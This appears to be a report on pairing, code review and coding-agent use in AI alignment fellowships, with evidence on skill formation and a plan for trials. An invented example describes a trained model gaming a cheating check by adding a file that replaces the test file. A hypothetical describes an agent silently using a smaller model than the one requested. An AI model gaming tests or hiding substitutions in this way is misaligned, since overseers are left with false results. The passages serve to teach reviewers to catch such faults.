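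Someone other than the mentor may still read the code. Hughes and Perez want a project's main contributors to review its core code once the project is in extended project mode. Perez's collaborators also meet weekly without him, which gives them a chance to look at code together, though he describes the meeting as a way to get feedback and stay coordinated. In *About My Job*, a senior research manager says that some colleagues also offer engineering support and code review. An organizer can ask each mentor at the start who will read the fellow's code, and assign a research manager or another fellow if nobody will.

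Mentors who have no time to review code can check a few records in the weekly meeting. The mentor picks rows of the results file at random, and the fellow opens the full prompt, reply and score for each. If a bug affects one row in five, a sample of three rows will include an affected row about half the time, and a sample of ten will include one about 89% of the time. Checking ten rows takes perhaps ten minutes, though the mentor may still overlook the bug in an affected row.

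## Pairing and review when AI agents write the code

A mentor who doesn't read the code relies on the fellow having read it. That was a safe assumption when fellows typed the code themselves. But a fellow can use a coding agent, an AI system that writes, runs and changes code with little step-by-step direction, and bring a plot to the weekly meeting without having read the script that produced it. In that case, possibly nobody has read the script.

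When agents write the code, a pairing partner has less typing to watch and the trainee has more output to judge. Newcomers also start reviewing code in their first week, before they have made many of the mistakes from which reviewers learn where to look.

### How much code agents now write

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The figure covers only code merged for production. Anthropic's leaders have put the share at 90% or more when they include scripts and experimental code, which is mostly what fellows write. Anthropic sells Claude and gives its staff early access to new models, so other groups may have much lower shares. The typical Anthropic engineer now merges eight times as much code a day as in 2024, though the company says this almost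 certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

Outside the labs, *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's technology chief asked engineers to double their merged pull requests within a year, and the company paid for AI tools without usage limits. Among the 564 developers with at least three active months, the average rose from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026 (2.09 times as many). AI may not account for the whole increase, because developers chose when to start using it and other things changed at the company too. The paper's more cautious estimate of the gain from AI is 1.46 times.

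The company's total volume of pull requests grew 3.1 times while its pool of reviewers grew only 1.5 times, and review changed accordingly:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review that included a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Multiplying these shares by the monthly averages gives about eight commented pull requests per developer per month before and about nine afterwards. A junior developer there may have received as much written feedback as before, but on a much smaller part of their work. The averages don't show whether juniors got their share of the comments.

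He and colleagues found no rise in the share of pull requests that undo earlier ones, which is some evidence against a sudden drop in quality. This is less reassuring for research code, because users complain when a product breaks, while a wrong number in an experiment may go unnoticed.

### One researcher's workflow with agents

In mid-2026, an empirical researcher who mostly used Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, described a good working day. The researcher puts an idea into a Slack channel of lab notes that the agent can read, then settles on a concrete experiment. The agent runs it from start to finish on a rented processor while the researcher does something else. The researcher then reads and edits the agent's report and adds it to a collection of earlier ones. Several experiments can run at once, though the researcher warns that switching between them is tiring.

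The researcher treats the write-up of one experiment as the unit of work, much as software engineers treat the pull request. Each write-up gives one main result, what the agent did, why the result is interesting, the limitations, and enough detail to rerun the experiment. A colleague who knows the field but not the experiment should be able to follow it.

A mentor can comment on such a write-up more easily than on 400 lines of code, and it contains more than a slide does. But a clear write-up no longer shows that the fellow understands the experiment, because an agent may have drafted it. The researcher asks for the result first, then the experimental detail, and the interpretation last. A fellow could have the agent leave out the interpretation, then write that part without its help.

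The researcher spends more time reviewing the agent's work than on anything else. For a complicated experiment, the researcher asks the agent for a single file that reproduces the main result, reads the whole file, and runs it to see whether the effect appears. This takes much less effort than reading the whole codebase.

But a reproduction can repeat the original mistake. Suppose the agent's first script dropped every reply that hit the length limit and saved the rest. A single-file reproduction that starts from the saved replies will give the same figure, and the fellow will trust that figure more. The reproduction should start from the raw replies, and it is a stronger test if a fresh agent session writes it from a description of the experiment without seeing the first script.

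Most of the work is exploratory, so the researcher needs only a quick look for major errors until other work depends on a result. This resembles the rule that Hughes and Perez apply to human-written code, and newcomers may find it equally hard to notice when a result has reached that point. A fellow could end each write-up with a list of the earlier results it relies on, and read the code behind any result that appears on a second list.

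The researcher also wants to be able to trace each saved file to the code that made it, and to get the same output when rerunning a script with the same settings. A reviewer needs both, because otherwise a fellow who finds a bug on Friday may not know which of the week's figures it affected.

A reader commenting on Perez's tips asked whether implementation speed still matters, arguing that anyone with an agent can now run a batch of experiments soon after discussing an idea. The reader thought the hard part is keeping the direction and understanding what the results mean. Many more people can meet Perez's next-day standard with an agent, so meeting it is weaker evidence about a collaborator than it was in 2024. A mentor could keep the deadline and ask the fellow to explain the next day how they know the idea worked.

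Choosing a research direction may not remain a human strength either. Anthropic picked 129 moments when one of its researchers had made a poor choice and taken a detour during an investigation, and asked Claude models for the next step. A Claude judge that could see how each session ended preferred the suggestion from the best model of November 2025 to the researcher's choice in 51% of cases, and the one from the best model of April 2026 in 64%. In 127 other cases, where the researcher's next move was strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. Fellows can therefore get useful ideas by asking an agent for next steps, but they should rank their own list first, since mentors use that list to see how they think.

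### What people learn when an AI writes the code

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports the experiment closest to a fellow's first week, a test of whether developers learn a new programming library as well with AI help as without it. Judy Hanwen Shen, then in the Anthropic Fellows Program, and Alex Tamkin of Anthropic recruited 52 people who had used Python for more than a year but had never used Trio, a library for running several operations at once. Half had a chat assistant that could see their code and write the full answer on request, and the rest worked without one.

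Everyone had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, then took a 14-question quiz without AI. The group with the assistant scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz (0.74 standard deviations, p = 0.01). Anthropic's summary gives the averages as 50% and 67%, a difference of 17 percentage points, although 4.15 points is closer to 15% of the total. The group with the assistant finished about two minutes faster, which could easily be chance. The gap in scores was widest on debugging questions, probably because people without the assistant ran into more errors and had to fix them.

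How people used the assistant mattered a good deal. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the users into six patterns:

| Pattern | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
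| Delegated everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then delegated | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had the assistant do the debugging repeatedly | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

The two people with the highest average let the assistant write their code, as the delegators did, but then asked it follow-up questions. The groups are tiny and people chose their own approach, so the better learners may just have been more curious. Asking questions takes a fellow only a few minutes, though, so it is worth trying even on this evidence.

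Agents that edit files directly leave even less for the user to do. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) asked 54 computer science students to build a small web game, randomly giving them either an agent that edited the code or a chatbot that offered only generic snippets of up to five lines. The agent users built more accurate games but then scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower on questions about their own code. When everyone had to extend their game with only the chatbot, the agent users did little better than the others despite starting from better code. They still preferred the agent.

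Among agent users, novices submitted games as accurate as those of stronger programmers but understood them less. A mentor who judges fellows by finished experiments may therefore have trouble telling who needs help. Balepur and colleagues also found lower comprehension among students who pasted in the task description as a prompt or accepted edits automatically. A mentor sitting beside a fellow can spot both habits immediately.

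*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found a similar result for logic puzzles. People who had asked for AI help later solved 3.42 puzzle items a minute on their own, compared with 3.86 for those who hadn't. Participants chose whether to ask, so weaker solvers may have asked more.

None of these experiments involved alignment fellows or lasted more than a couple of hours. Both coding studies used models that were old by 2026 standards, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Shen and Tamkin expect a larger loss of learning with agents, because users no longer have to work out what to ask. They didn't compare the assistant with a human partner, the comparison that would matter most to an organizer deciding whether to keep pairing.

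### What programmes tell trainees and applicants

Applicants face stricter rules on AI use than the researchers they hope to join follow in their own work. Under MATS's *Frequently asked questions*, applicants may not use language models to write any part of an application unless a particular test or form allows it. MATS monitors for violations and may disqualify applicants. Depending on the track and mentor, it may also ask for interviews, work tests or coding assessments, so applicants have to check the rule for each one. Nanda, for example, allows model-written code.

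A ban on AI is difficult to enforce remotely. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot, 35% of the participants told to work without AI used it anyway, and about 25% still did after stricter warnings. The researchers changed recruitment platforms and checked compliance with screen recordings. If a test allows agents, scores on the finished code may hide differences in skill, as they did among Balepur and colleagues' students. An organizer could allow agents and then spend 15 minutes asking each finalist to explain the code with no agent open.

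Courses face a similar choice. ARENA planned to use the optional first week of its seventh run to cover good coding practice, version control, and using GPT-3 and GPT-4 to learn faster. *A Proposal for a Better ARENA* describes safety research itself as self-directed coding with language models. But participants may learn what correct code looks like from ARENA's exercises. One compromise is to have pairs write the early exercises by hand and use agents in the final project week.

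The open-source astrophysics project TARDIS has a rule that alignment fellowships could adopt almost unchanged. Its *AI and LLM Usage Policy* requires contributors to tell their mentor about any AI use, in conversation or in the pull request, and to be able to explain all AI-written code they submit. Contributors who break either requirement are immediately disqualified. A fellowship would probably want a milder penalty, because a fellow who fears disqualification will hide the code they don't understand.

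### Choosing what to read

The numbers in this example are assumptions. A fellow runs four agent sessions a day, each producing 400 lines of code, and reads 300 lines an hour. Reading everything would take

4 × 400 ÷ 300 ≈ 5.3 hours,

which leaves less than three hours of an eight-hour day for planning, reading results and talking to people. If she is new and reads 150 lines an hour, it would take almost 11 hours. She can run fewer sessions, read less of each, or do some of both.

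Two sessions a day would cut the reading to 2 hours and 40 minutes. That may be sensible in the first weeks, but by the second month she will probably want all four and have to be selective. One day's choice could look like this:

| What the agent wrote | What she reads | Time |
|---|---|---|
| A scoring function that later experiments will share | The 150 lines that select, drop and score replies | 30 min |
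| A fine-tuning run that will take all night | The 100 lines that split the data, build the prompts and set the options | 20 min |
| Plots for the weekly meeting | The 50 lines that load and filter the results | 10 min |
| A quick test of a new idea | No code, but ten complete prompts and replies | 10 min |

She reads 300 of the 1,600 lines in an hour and spends ten more minutes on the prompts and replies. The lines she reads all affect a number that someone will use, or a run that is expensive to repeat. The other 1,300 are mostly file handling, progress messages and plot formatting. A beginner could also read one whole session each day, chosen at random, to learn what agents put in the parts she usually skips. If that were the scoring session, her reading would take two hours in all.

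This can still miss mistakes. If the agent couldn't load the model she asked for in the quick test and used a smaller one, all ten prompts and replies would look normal. She would notice only if each saved reply included the name of the model that wrote it, so she should ask for that in the instructions she gives every session.

A second agent can read the lines she skips. Anthropic now has an automated Claude reviewer read proposed changes before they merge, and estimates that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. Those were product failures, and an agent may be worse at noticing when an experiment measures the wrong thing, especially if nobody has told it what the experiment is for.

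Her mentor can read far less. At four sessions a day, the fellow's agents produce 8,000 lines of code in a five-day week, and the mentor can read 75 of them in 15 minutes, less than 1%. The mentor should therefore pick a number on a slide and ask the fellow to find the lines that produced it. If she can't find them within a few minutes, she probably hasn't read them.

### Pairing over an agent's output

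A fellow who works with an agent is always the navigator, since the agent doesn't get tired and nothing prompts them to switch roles. The agent can finish writing a loop before the fellow has thought about what the loop should do. Writing down the plan and the expected result first gives the fellow something to compare the code with.

Agents also answer the small questions that juniors used to ask their seniors. In *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026), an interview study of junior software developers, 12 of 13 accounts say that questions to seniors about syntax, libraries and implementation disappeared. Juniors still asked seniors about project conventions, business rules and architecture. An employee quoted by Anthropic described each request that now goes to Claude as "a lost bid for human collaboration".

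When fellows ask an agent for help instead of a mentor, the mentor saves time but loses an easy way to learn what they misunderstand. A fellow who asks a mentor how to load a results file may reveal that she is loading the wrong one, whereas an agent may load the wrong file for her. Mentors who want to hear about such confusions now have to schedule time for it.

A pairing session can be built around review. The senior spends ten minutes reviewing an agent's latest change aloud, then watches the fellow review the next one. Neither needs to type much, and the fellow sees how the senior judges code that neither of them wrote.

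Mentors can also borrow from a proposal for the labs. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) want independent auditors to pick pieces of research and have the people responsible explain them without AI help, as in a thesis defence. They point out that Anthropic counted Claude as "leading" 26% of its research and development work in August 2026, and that its definition of "leading" requires a human to supervise and approve the work but not to understand it. A team that failed an audit would have to stop developing the affected work until it had fixed the problem.

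The proposal requires a thorough understanding of the design, the code's behaviour and the process, and good familiarity with the findings and their analysis. It doesn't require anyone to explain why a neural network behaves as it does. Only one team member has to understand each part, which wouldn't work for training because one strong fellow could answer for everyone. A mentor should question each fellow separately and expect as much depth on the analysis as on the code.

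Telling fellows in advance that they will have to explain the code probably helps. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions did more checking. Balepur and colleagues didn't warn their students that questions would follow, so the students who used agents may have read less carefully than a fellow who expects to explain the code.

In an invented example of such a check, a fellow reports that a new training method cuts a model's rate of cheating on coding tasks from 18% of 200 tasks to 9%. An agent wrote the code. Her mentor points to the 9% and asks what counts as cheating. She opens the function and correctly explains that it flags any attempt to edit the test file. The mentor then asks what happens if the model leaves that file alone and adds a second file that replaces it.

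She doesn't know. They read 20 unflagged replies from the newly trained model and find three that do this. She widens the check and reruns it on all the saved replies, which takes a minute because she doesn't have to query the model again. The rates are now 19% before training and 21% after. The model had learned a different way to cheat, and the agent's check covered only the old one.

She understood what the function did but had never asked what it left out. The mentor keeps the figure out of the draft and asks her to bring two more ways of cheating that the new check might miss, which she should work out before asking the agent.

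## How far the evidence shows that these practices teach research skills

Nobody appears to have measured whether pairing or code review makes alignment fellows better researchers. The closest evidence is what MATS and Anthropic publish about their fellows' progress and careers. Those figures cover whole programmes, which also provide mentors, computing budgets and dozens of ambitious peers, so they can't isolate the effect of pairing or review.

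### What MATS asks its participants

MATS has published the most detail. The *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* (Drew, Vaughan and colleagues, 2024) covers 63 participants, most of whom spent ten weeks in Berkeley. They rated themselves out of 10 at the beginning and the end:

| Skill | What MATS asked about | Average change |
|---|---|---|
| Technical skill | Strength of the skills needed for their own research direction | +1.53 |
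| Breadth | Understanding of what the major alignment organizations work on | +1.93 |
| Research taste | Ability to revise a research direction, notice confusion and abandon unproductive work | +1.35 |
| Theory of change | Strength of their picture of AI risk and of their plans to reduce it | +1.25 |

The biggest gain was in breadth, which owes little to pairing or code review. Either practice could have contributed to the gains in technical skill and taste, but so could ten weeks of research in any form, and MATS reports no comparison group, such as applicants it narrowly rejected. Self-ratings also change when people learn what good work looks like. Some participants rated themselves lower at the end, and the organizers suggest that they may have realized how much they didn't know. Watching an expert debug for an hour might also lead a fellow to give a lower self-rating.

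Mentors rated the participants on the same four skills, and the average ratings were 7.4 for technical skill and 7.2 for taste. They did this only once, halfway through, so the ratings can't show improvement.

The same survey has no question about pairing or code review. Pairing comes up only in the description of Neel Nanda's training phase. In that phase, 30 people spent three weeks on lectures, reading groups and research challenges with "extensive pair programming" before his usual sprint in pairs. Ten went on to the main programme. MATS thinks the phase was probably worthwhile for the others too, partly because 14 more people audited it with no chance of going further. But as far as MATS knows, none of the auditors finished the sprint. Their attendance is evidence that people wanted Nanda's teaching, but it is little evidence about working in pairs.

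Some of the other answers probably include pairing implicitly. Mentorship was the most valuable part of the programme for 38% of participants, and half of the rest chose their peers. Pairing with someone senior would count as mentorship, and pairing with another newcomer would come under peers.

MATS asked much more specific questions about research managers. Participants estimated how large a grant they would have accepted in place of their meetings with a manager (the median was $1,000), how many extra productive hours the meetings had given them over the ten weeks (10), and how much more they had accomplished (10%). They also said whether their mentor could and would have given the same help. MATS could ask the same questions about pairing sessions and code reviews with very little effort. The answers would still be guesses, but they would be about the practices themselves.

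MATS also surveyed participants in its extension phase, which ran from April to July 2024. Of the 36 participants, 16 replied near the end and 18 about five months later. Many had worked things out by trial and error. Most saw this as a natural part of research, while others would have liked structured resources, technical mentorship or pair programming. Respondents struggled mostly with research methods and the details of machine learning, and less with basic programming. A senior partner is well placed to help with those problems, and mentors were less available in the extension than in the main programme. But the fact that some participants wanted pair programming is weak evidence that it works, and the organizers warn that those who replied may not represent the rest.

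A later survey went to alumni of all cohorts, and 123 replied. In its analysis, MATS (2026) counts what they credited:

| What alumni credited MATS with | Respondents |
|---|---|
| More research or technical skill | 32 |
| A stronger résumé | 30 |
| Professional connections | 24 |
| A reference from their mentor | 21 |
| One-to-one support from MATS staff | 13 |
| Other | 6 |

The commentary on these counts wrongly ranks skill behind connections and résumés, although skill comes first in the table. Résumés and references could fairly be combined as credentials, which would give them 51 mentions to skill's 32. Nobody asked the 32 alumni who mentioned skill which activity had taught them. Alumni also chose whether to reply, and MATS warns that engaged and successful ones are over-represented.

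### Why a better survey would not be enough

If MATS asked every fellow how many hours they had paired, comparing those who paired a lot with those who didn't would not isolate the effect of pairing, because the two groups would differ in many other ways. In the winter 2023-24 programme, some mentors accepted a third of their applicants and others fewer than 3%. Mentors who like to pair may also choose different fellows and pitch different projects. Compute budgets vary too. For winter 2027, MATS offers fellows on technical tracks up to $16,000 a month and others up to $8,000, while Anthropic gives its fellows about $15,000. Fellows with more compute can run more experiments, and so get more practice at interpreting results.

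The usual remedy is to adjust for what people were like when they applied, but this would leave most of the differences between fellows in place. *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* (MATS, 2026), from an unsigned collection of 31 analyses of MATS's selection process generated in May, used coding test scores, education and reviewers' judgements to predict how mentors would later rate fellows. The predictors accounted for 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in three successive cohorts. (The commentary gives the figure as under 25%, which is true only of the first.) Each calculation covered only 55 to 67 fellows, so some of what the predictors accounted for is probably chance. MATS attributes much of the remaining variation to things that happen after people apply, such as how well they suit their mentor and project. Mentors' ratings are also noisy.

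Mentors' ratings have another weakness. Mentors score fellows on domain skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to the mission, and pairing ought to affect the second more than the fourth. MATS's *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* (2026) reports that a single factor, which MATS interprets as overall quality, accounts for 60% to 69% of the variation in the four scores. If the scores were unrelated, the largest factor would account for about 25%. If every pair of scores had the same correlation *r*, its share would be

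(1 + 3*r*) ÷ 4,

so a share of 60% implies a correlation of about 0.47, and 69% implies about 0.59.

MATS calls this a halo effect, meaning that mentors who are impressed by a fellow rate that fellow higher on everything. Able fellows may instead be good at all four. The data can't distinguish the two explanations, but under either one, a gain in research execution alone would be hard to see. The average rating has stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 for four cohorts. Mentors may be grading fellows against each other, in which case a change that improved everyone wouldn't change the average.

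### What Anthropic's figures measure

Anthropic reports that more than 200 fellows have taken part since early 2025, that over 65% have published work from their fellowship, and that over 35% of those in past cohorts joined the company full-time. These figures appear to come from its own records, so they should be less biased by who chooses to answer a survey. Outsiders can also, in principle, check the publications.

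But publication depends on the mentor as well as the fellow. A fellow can carry out a mentor's good idea, with compute Anthropic pays for, and get a paper without having learned to choose an experiment. Another fellow might learn a great deal by spending four months finding out that an idea was wrong, and have nothing to publish. Anthropic doesn't say how many fellows paired with their mentors or had their code reviewed, or whether those fellows published more.

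The hiring figure has a similar problem. Anthropic selects people largely for their ability to carry out research, then hires some of them after watching them work for four months. Being hired is good evidence that someone has the skill by the end, but they may well have had it when they arrived.

Anthropic's 65% is not comparable with the MATS extension's publication rate of about 75%. MATS counted blog posts and codebases as well as papers, and the extension took only people who had a mentor's endorsement, outside funding and a good research plan. Publication rates also depend on how long people have had to publish. In the alumni survey, 75% of respondents from one cohort had published something since MATS, compared with 33% from the cohort about six months later. The difference in time probably accounts for much of that gap.

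Career figures are even less direct evidence of whether these practices teach research skills. MATS said in a mailing that 80% of its pre-2025 alumni work directly in AI safety or security, but most of them wanted such a job before they applied.

### The arguments for and against

The best reason to believe that these practices teach research skills is that people in different positions describe the same benefits, and it seems unlikely that all of them are mistaken. ARENA's participants say they learned from their partners, FAR.AI promises pairing and review to scientists it wants to hire, Hughes recommends shared codebases as a way to learn, and some participants in the MATS extension missed having a partner.

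However, these accounts are less independent than they look. ARENA drew on Redwood's curriculum, and Hughes worked with Perez and then taught engineering workshops at MATS. In a field this small, people carry their beliefs about training from one programme to the next. Agreement is stronger evidence when people are free to disagree, and participants in ARENA's eighth run disagreed about pairing more than about anything else.

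Quick correction is also a plausible way for these practices to teach research skills. A partner or reviewer can correct a mistake within minutes or a day, whereas a fellow working alone may build on it for a week. But correcting a mistake doesn't necessarily teach someone to find the next one. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, people learned more about debugging without an AI assistant than with one, and a senior who fixes every bug on sight could have much the same effect as the assistant. This is more a problem with bad pairing than with pairing itself, since a senior can ask a question and wait, but no programme publishes how often its seniors do that.

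Supporters can also argue that research judgement is hard to write down, so newcomers have to pick it up by working with someone who has it. That would explain why surveys and written advice capture so little of the benefit. But the same argument could be used to defend any practice, even a useless one, so it is weak unless the skill shows up in what people do. For example, someone who can't explain how they recognize suspicious results should still be able to pick them out of a set of ten.

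The most common worry about this evidence is that testimonials come from people who completed the programs and were satisfied with them. This is a serious problem for recruitment pages and alumni surveys but a smaller one for courses. For example, almost everyone finished ARENA's eighth run, and its organizers published the complaints. It also isn't obvious that people who complete a program exaggerate the value of pairing any more than the value of lectures or other parts of the program.

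The objection that satisfaction isn't skill is harder to answer. TARA's high recommendation scores, or the 9.2 out of 10 from the winter 2023-24 MATS cohort, would look the same if participants had enjoyed the program without learning much. Satisfaction and skill can even move in opposite directions. Students in Balepur and colleagues' study preferred the coding agent, although it left them understanding their own programs less.

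Some successful mentors neither pair nor review code. Perez's norms don't include reading fellows' code, and a MATS biosecurity mentor refuses to debug it. This is good evidence that fellows can do well without a mentor who pairs, but weaker evidence that pairing doesn't help, because such mentors can choose fellows who already execute well, and someone else may be reading the code. A newcomer with weaker skills might fail in the same stream. A sceptic can fairly add that programmes that do pair also choose strong people, so their successes aren't evidence for pairing either.

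The case that pairing and code review teach research skills is therefore strongest for engineering habits, which a partner can see and correct immediately. It is weakest for choosing experiments, where a senior researcher's corrections may just pass on their opinions.

Controlled studies outside alignment offer some support. *The effectiveness of pair programming* (Hannay, Dybå and colleagues, 2009), a meta-analysis, found that pairs wrote somewhat better code and finished sooner than individuals but used more working hours. It also found signs that unfavourable studies had gone unpublished. *A Meta-Analysis of Pair-Programming in Computer Programming Courses* (Umapathy and Ritzhaupt, 2017) found that students who paired got better marks on assignments and exams. Experiments on code review mostly count the defects that reviewers find and seldom test what authors learn. These results may not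 carry over to fellowships, because most of the tasks had known solutions, the partners were often fellow students, and nobody had a coding agent.

### Designing a trial

An organizer could test either practice with the people already in a cohort. It is best to test one at a time and to describe it precisely, for example "one hour a week of pairing with a senior researcher on the fellow's own experiment, with the fellow typing". The trial could then run as follows:

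1. Give every fellow a short test in the first week. Put fellows with similar scores together in twos, and flip a coin to decide which of the two gets the pairing sessions.
2. Give the other fellow an hour a week with the same seniors, spent discussing results without opening the code. Otherwise the trial would measure the effect of extra attention.
3. Record how many sessions took place, and who typed.
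4. At the end, give everyone the same task, which nobody has seen before and which has nothing to do with their own project.
5. Remove names and dates from the answers, and have two graders score them without knowing who was in which group.

Fellows will know which group they are in, and those who don't pair will pick up some habits from those who do, which would make pairing look less effective than it is. An organizer who dislikes withholding something useful can give the sessions to half the cohort in the first five weeks and to the other half in the next five, with the test in between. But five weeks may be too short for much learning, and afterwards no untreated group is left to follow.

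One suitable final task is to find planted bugs. The organizer adds ten mistakes to a small working experiment of about 300 lines. Each produces wrong numbers without an error message, such as a scorer that counts empty replies as compliance, or a test set that shares questions with the training set. Fellows get 90 minutes to list the mistakes. Counting the bugs they find takes little judgement, but graders should subtract points for false alarms, because otherwise a fellow could score well by objecting to everything.

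The other task is to choose the next experiment. Fellows read a two-page summary of a project with its plots and a table of raw outputs, then propose three next steps in order, with reasons. Three senior researchers agree beforehand on what a strong answer contains. This comes closer to measuring research taste, but the grades depend on the seniors' opinions, so it's worth checking how often two graders agree before relying on the grades.

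Both tasks need supervision, preferably in person. A coding agent might find most of the planted bugs by itself, and a ban on agents is hard to enforce remotely, as Shen and Tamkin found in their pilots. An organizer who cares how fellows work with agents could add a second round that allows agents.

Programmes already collect several scores, but most would make poor outcomes for a trial. In winter 2023-24, 40% of the participants MATS accepted already had a perfect score on its general coding test, so the test could not measure any improvement in them. Across three later cohorts, scores on that test were also almost uncorrelated with mentors' ratings. Fellows also write research plans during the programme, and MATS's *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* (2026) gives the correlation between reviewers' grades for these plans and mentors' ratings as 0.23, 0.11 and 0.06 in three successive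 cohorts. The grades' correlations with later publications were close to zero.

The research-taste test that MATS gives some applicants is more promising. About 400 people took it for summer 2026. MATS's *Do additional Stage-2 signals add value over the composite?* (2026) found that the first of the test's two parts was the most useful addition to the main application score, though the improvement could be due to chance. The two parts overlap so much that the paper suggests dropping one. MATS could instead give one part to applicants and keep the other for the end of the programme.

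The organizer should first try any task on about ten experienced researchers and ten newcomers. If the two groups score about the same, the task doesn't measure research skill, and the results of any trial that uses it won't mean much.

### How many people a trial needs

Researchers usually plan for 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting an effect that really exists, and accept a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none. They express the effect in standard deviations, a measure of how much individual scores vary. With two groups of equal size and a two-sided test, the number of people needed in each is approximately

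2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ effect² = 15.7 ÷ effect².

With 20 people in each group, the smallest effect the trial can reliably detect is √(15.7 ÷ 20) = 0.89 standard deviations, or about 0.9 with a small correction for the sample size. The average fellow who paired would have to outscore about 82% of those who didn't, and few kinds of training produce an effect that large in ten weeks. The loss that Shen and Tamkin measured, 0.74 standard deviations, is large for an educational experiment, but a trial this size would detect such an effect only about six times in ten.

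To detect an effect of 0.5, the trial needs about 64 people in each group. The numbers rise quickly as the effect shrinks:

| True effect | People in each group | Total | Courses of 30, if everyone joins | Fellowship cohorts of 120, if half join |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 26 | 52 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 64 | 128 | 5 | 3 |
| 0.3 | 176 | 352 | 12 | 6 |

Suppose that, in an invented trial, fellows who paired find 5.4 of the ten planted bugs on average, the others find 4.4, and the standard deviation is 2. The difference of one bug is an effect size of 0.5. With 20 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −0.3 to 2.3 bugs, so the data are consistent with anything from no benefit to a very large one. With 64 in each group, the interval runs from 0.3 to 1.7. An organizer who saw the first result might conclude that pairing doesn't work and cancel it, even though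 the trial was too small to show that.

If scores on the starting test have a correlation of *r* with the final scores, adjusting for them reduces the required sample to about 1 − *r*² times its original size. With a correlation of 0.6, each group needs 41 people instead of 64. If 10% of people drop out, each group has to start with 46 to end with 41.

Assigning whole streams to pair or not would be simpler than assigning individuals, but it would also require more fellows. Fellows who share a mentor tend to resemble each other, so each one adds less information. With streams of four and a correlation of 0.1 between fellows in the same stream, each group would have to grow by a factor of 1 + (4 − 1) × 0.1 = 1.3, from 64 fellows to about 83.

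Most programmes will have to pool several cohorts. This has become easier at MATS, which announced a move to three fellowships a year (MATS, 2026). Each could supply perhaps 60 volunteers, and three cohorts would take about a year. ARENA held or scheduled three runs in 2026, so five would take roughly a year and a half. ARENA and similar courses could finish sooner by sharing one protocol.

Pooling results across cohorts works only if the organizers randomize within each cohort and compare fellows only with others in their cohort, because applicants, mentors and coding agents change from one cohort to the next. They also need several versions of the task, since alumni can tell newcomers what it involves. They should decide in advance how many cohorts to run. If they tested the results after each of five cohorts and stopped as soon as the difference became significant, the chance of a false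 positive would rise from 5% to about 14%.

Even a large trial measures the average effect on fellows, which may not be what matters most to a programme's organizers. In a discussion of the *MATS Summer 2023 Retrospective*, a comment on behalf of MATS called it plausible that the top one to five participants accounted for most of the programme's impact, which is difficult to judge until 3 to 12 months afterwards. Organizers can't run a separate trial on five people, but they can record who was in which group and check what everyone has done a year later.
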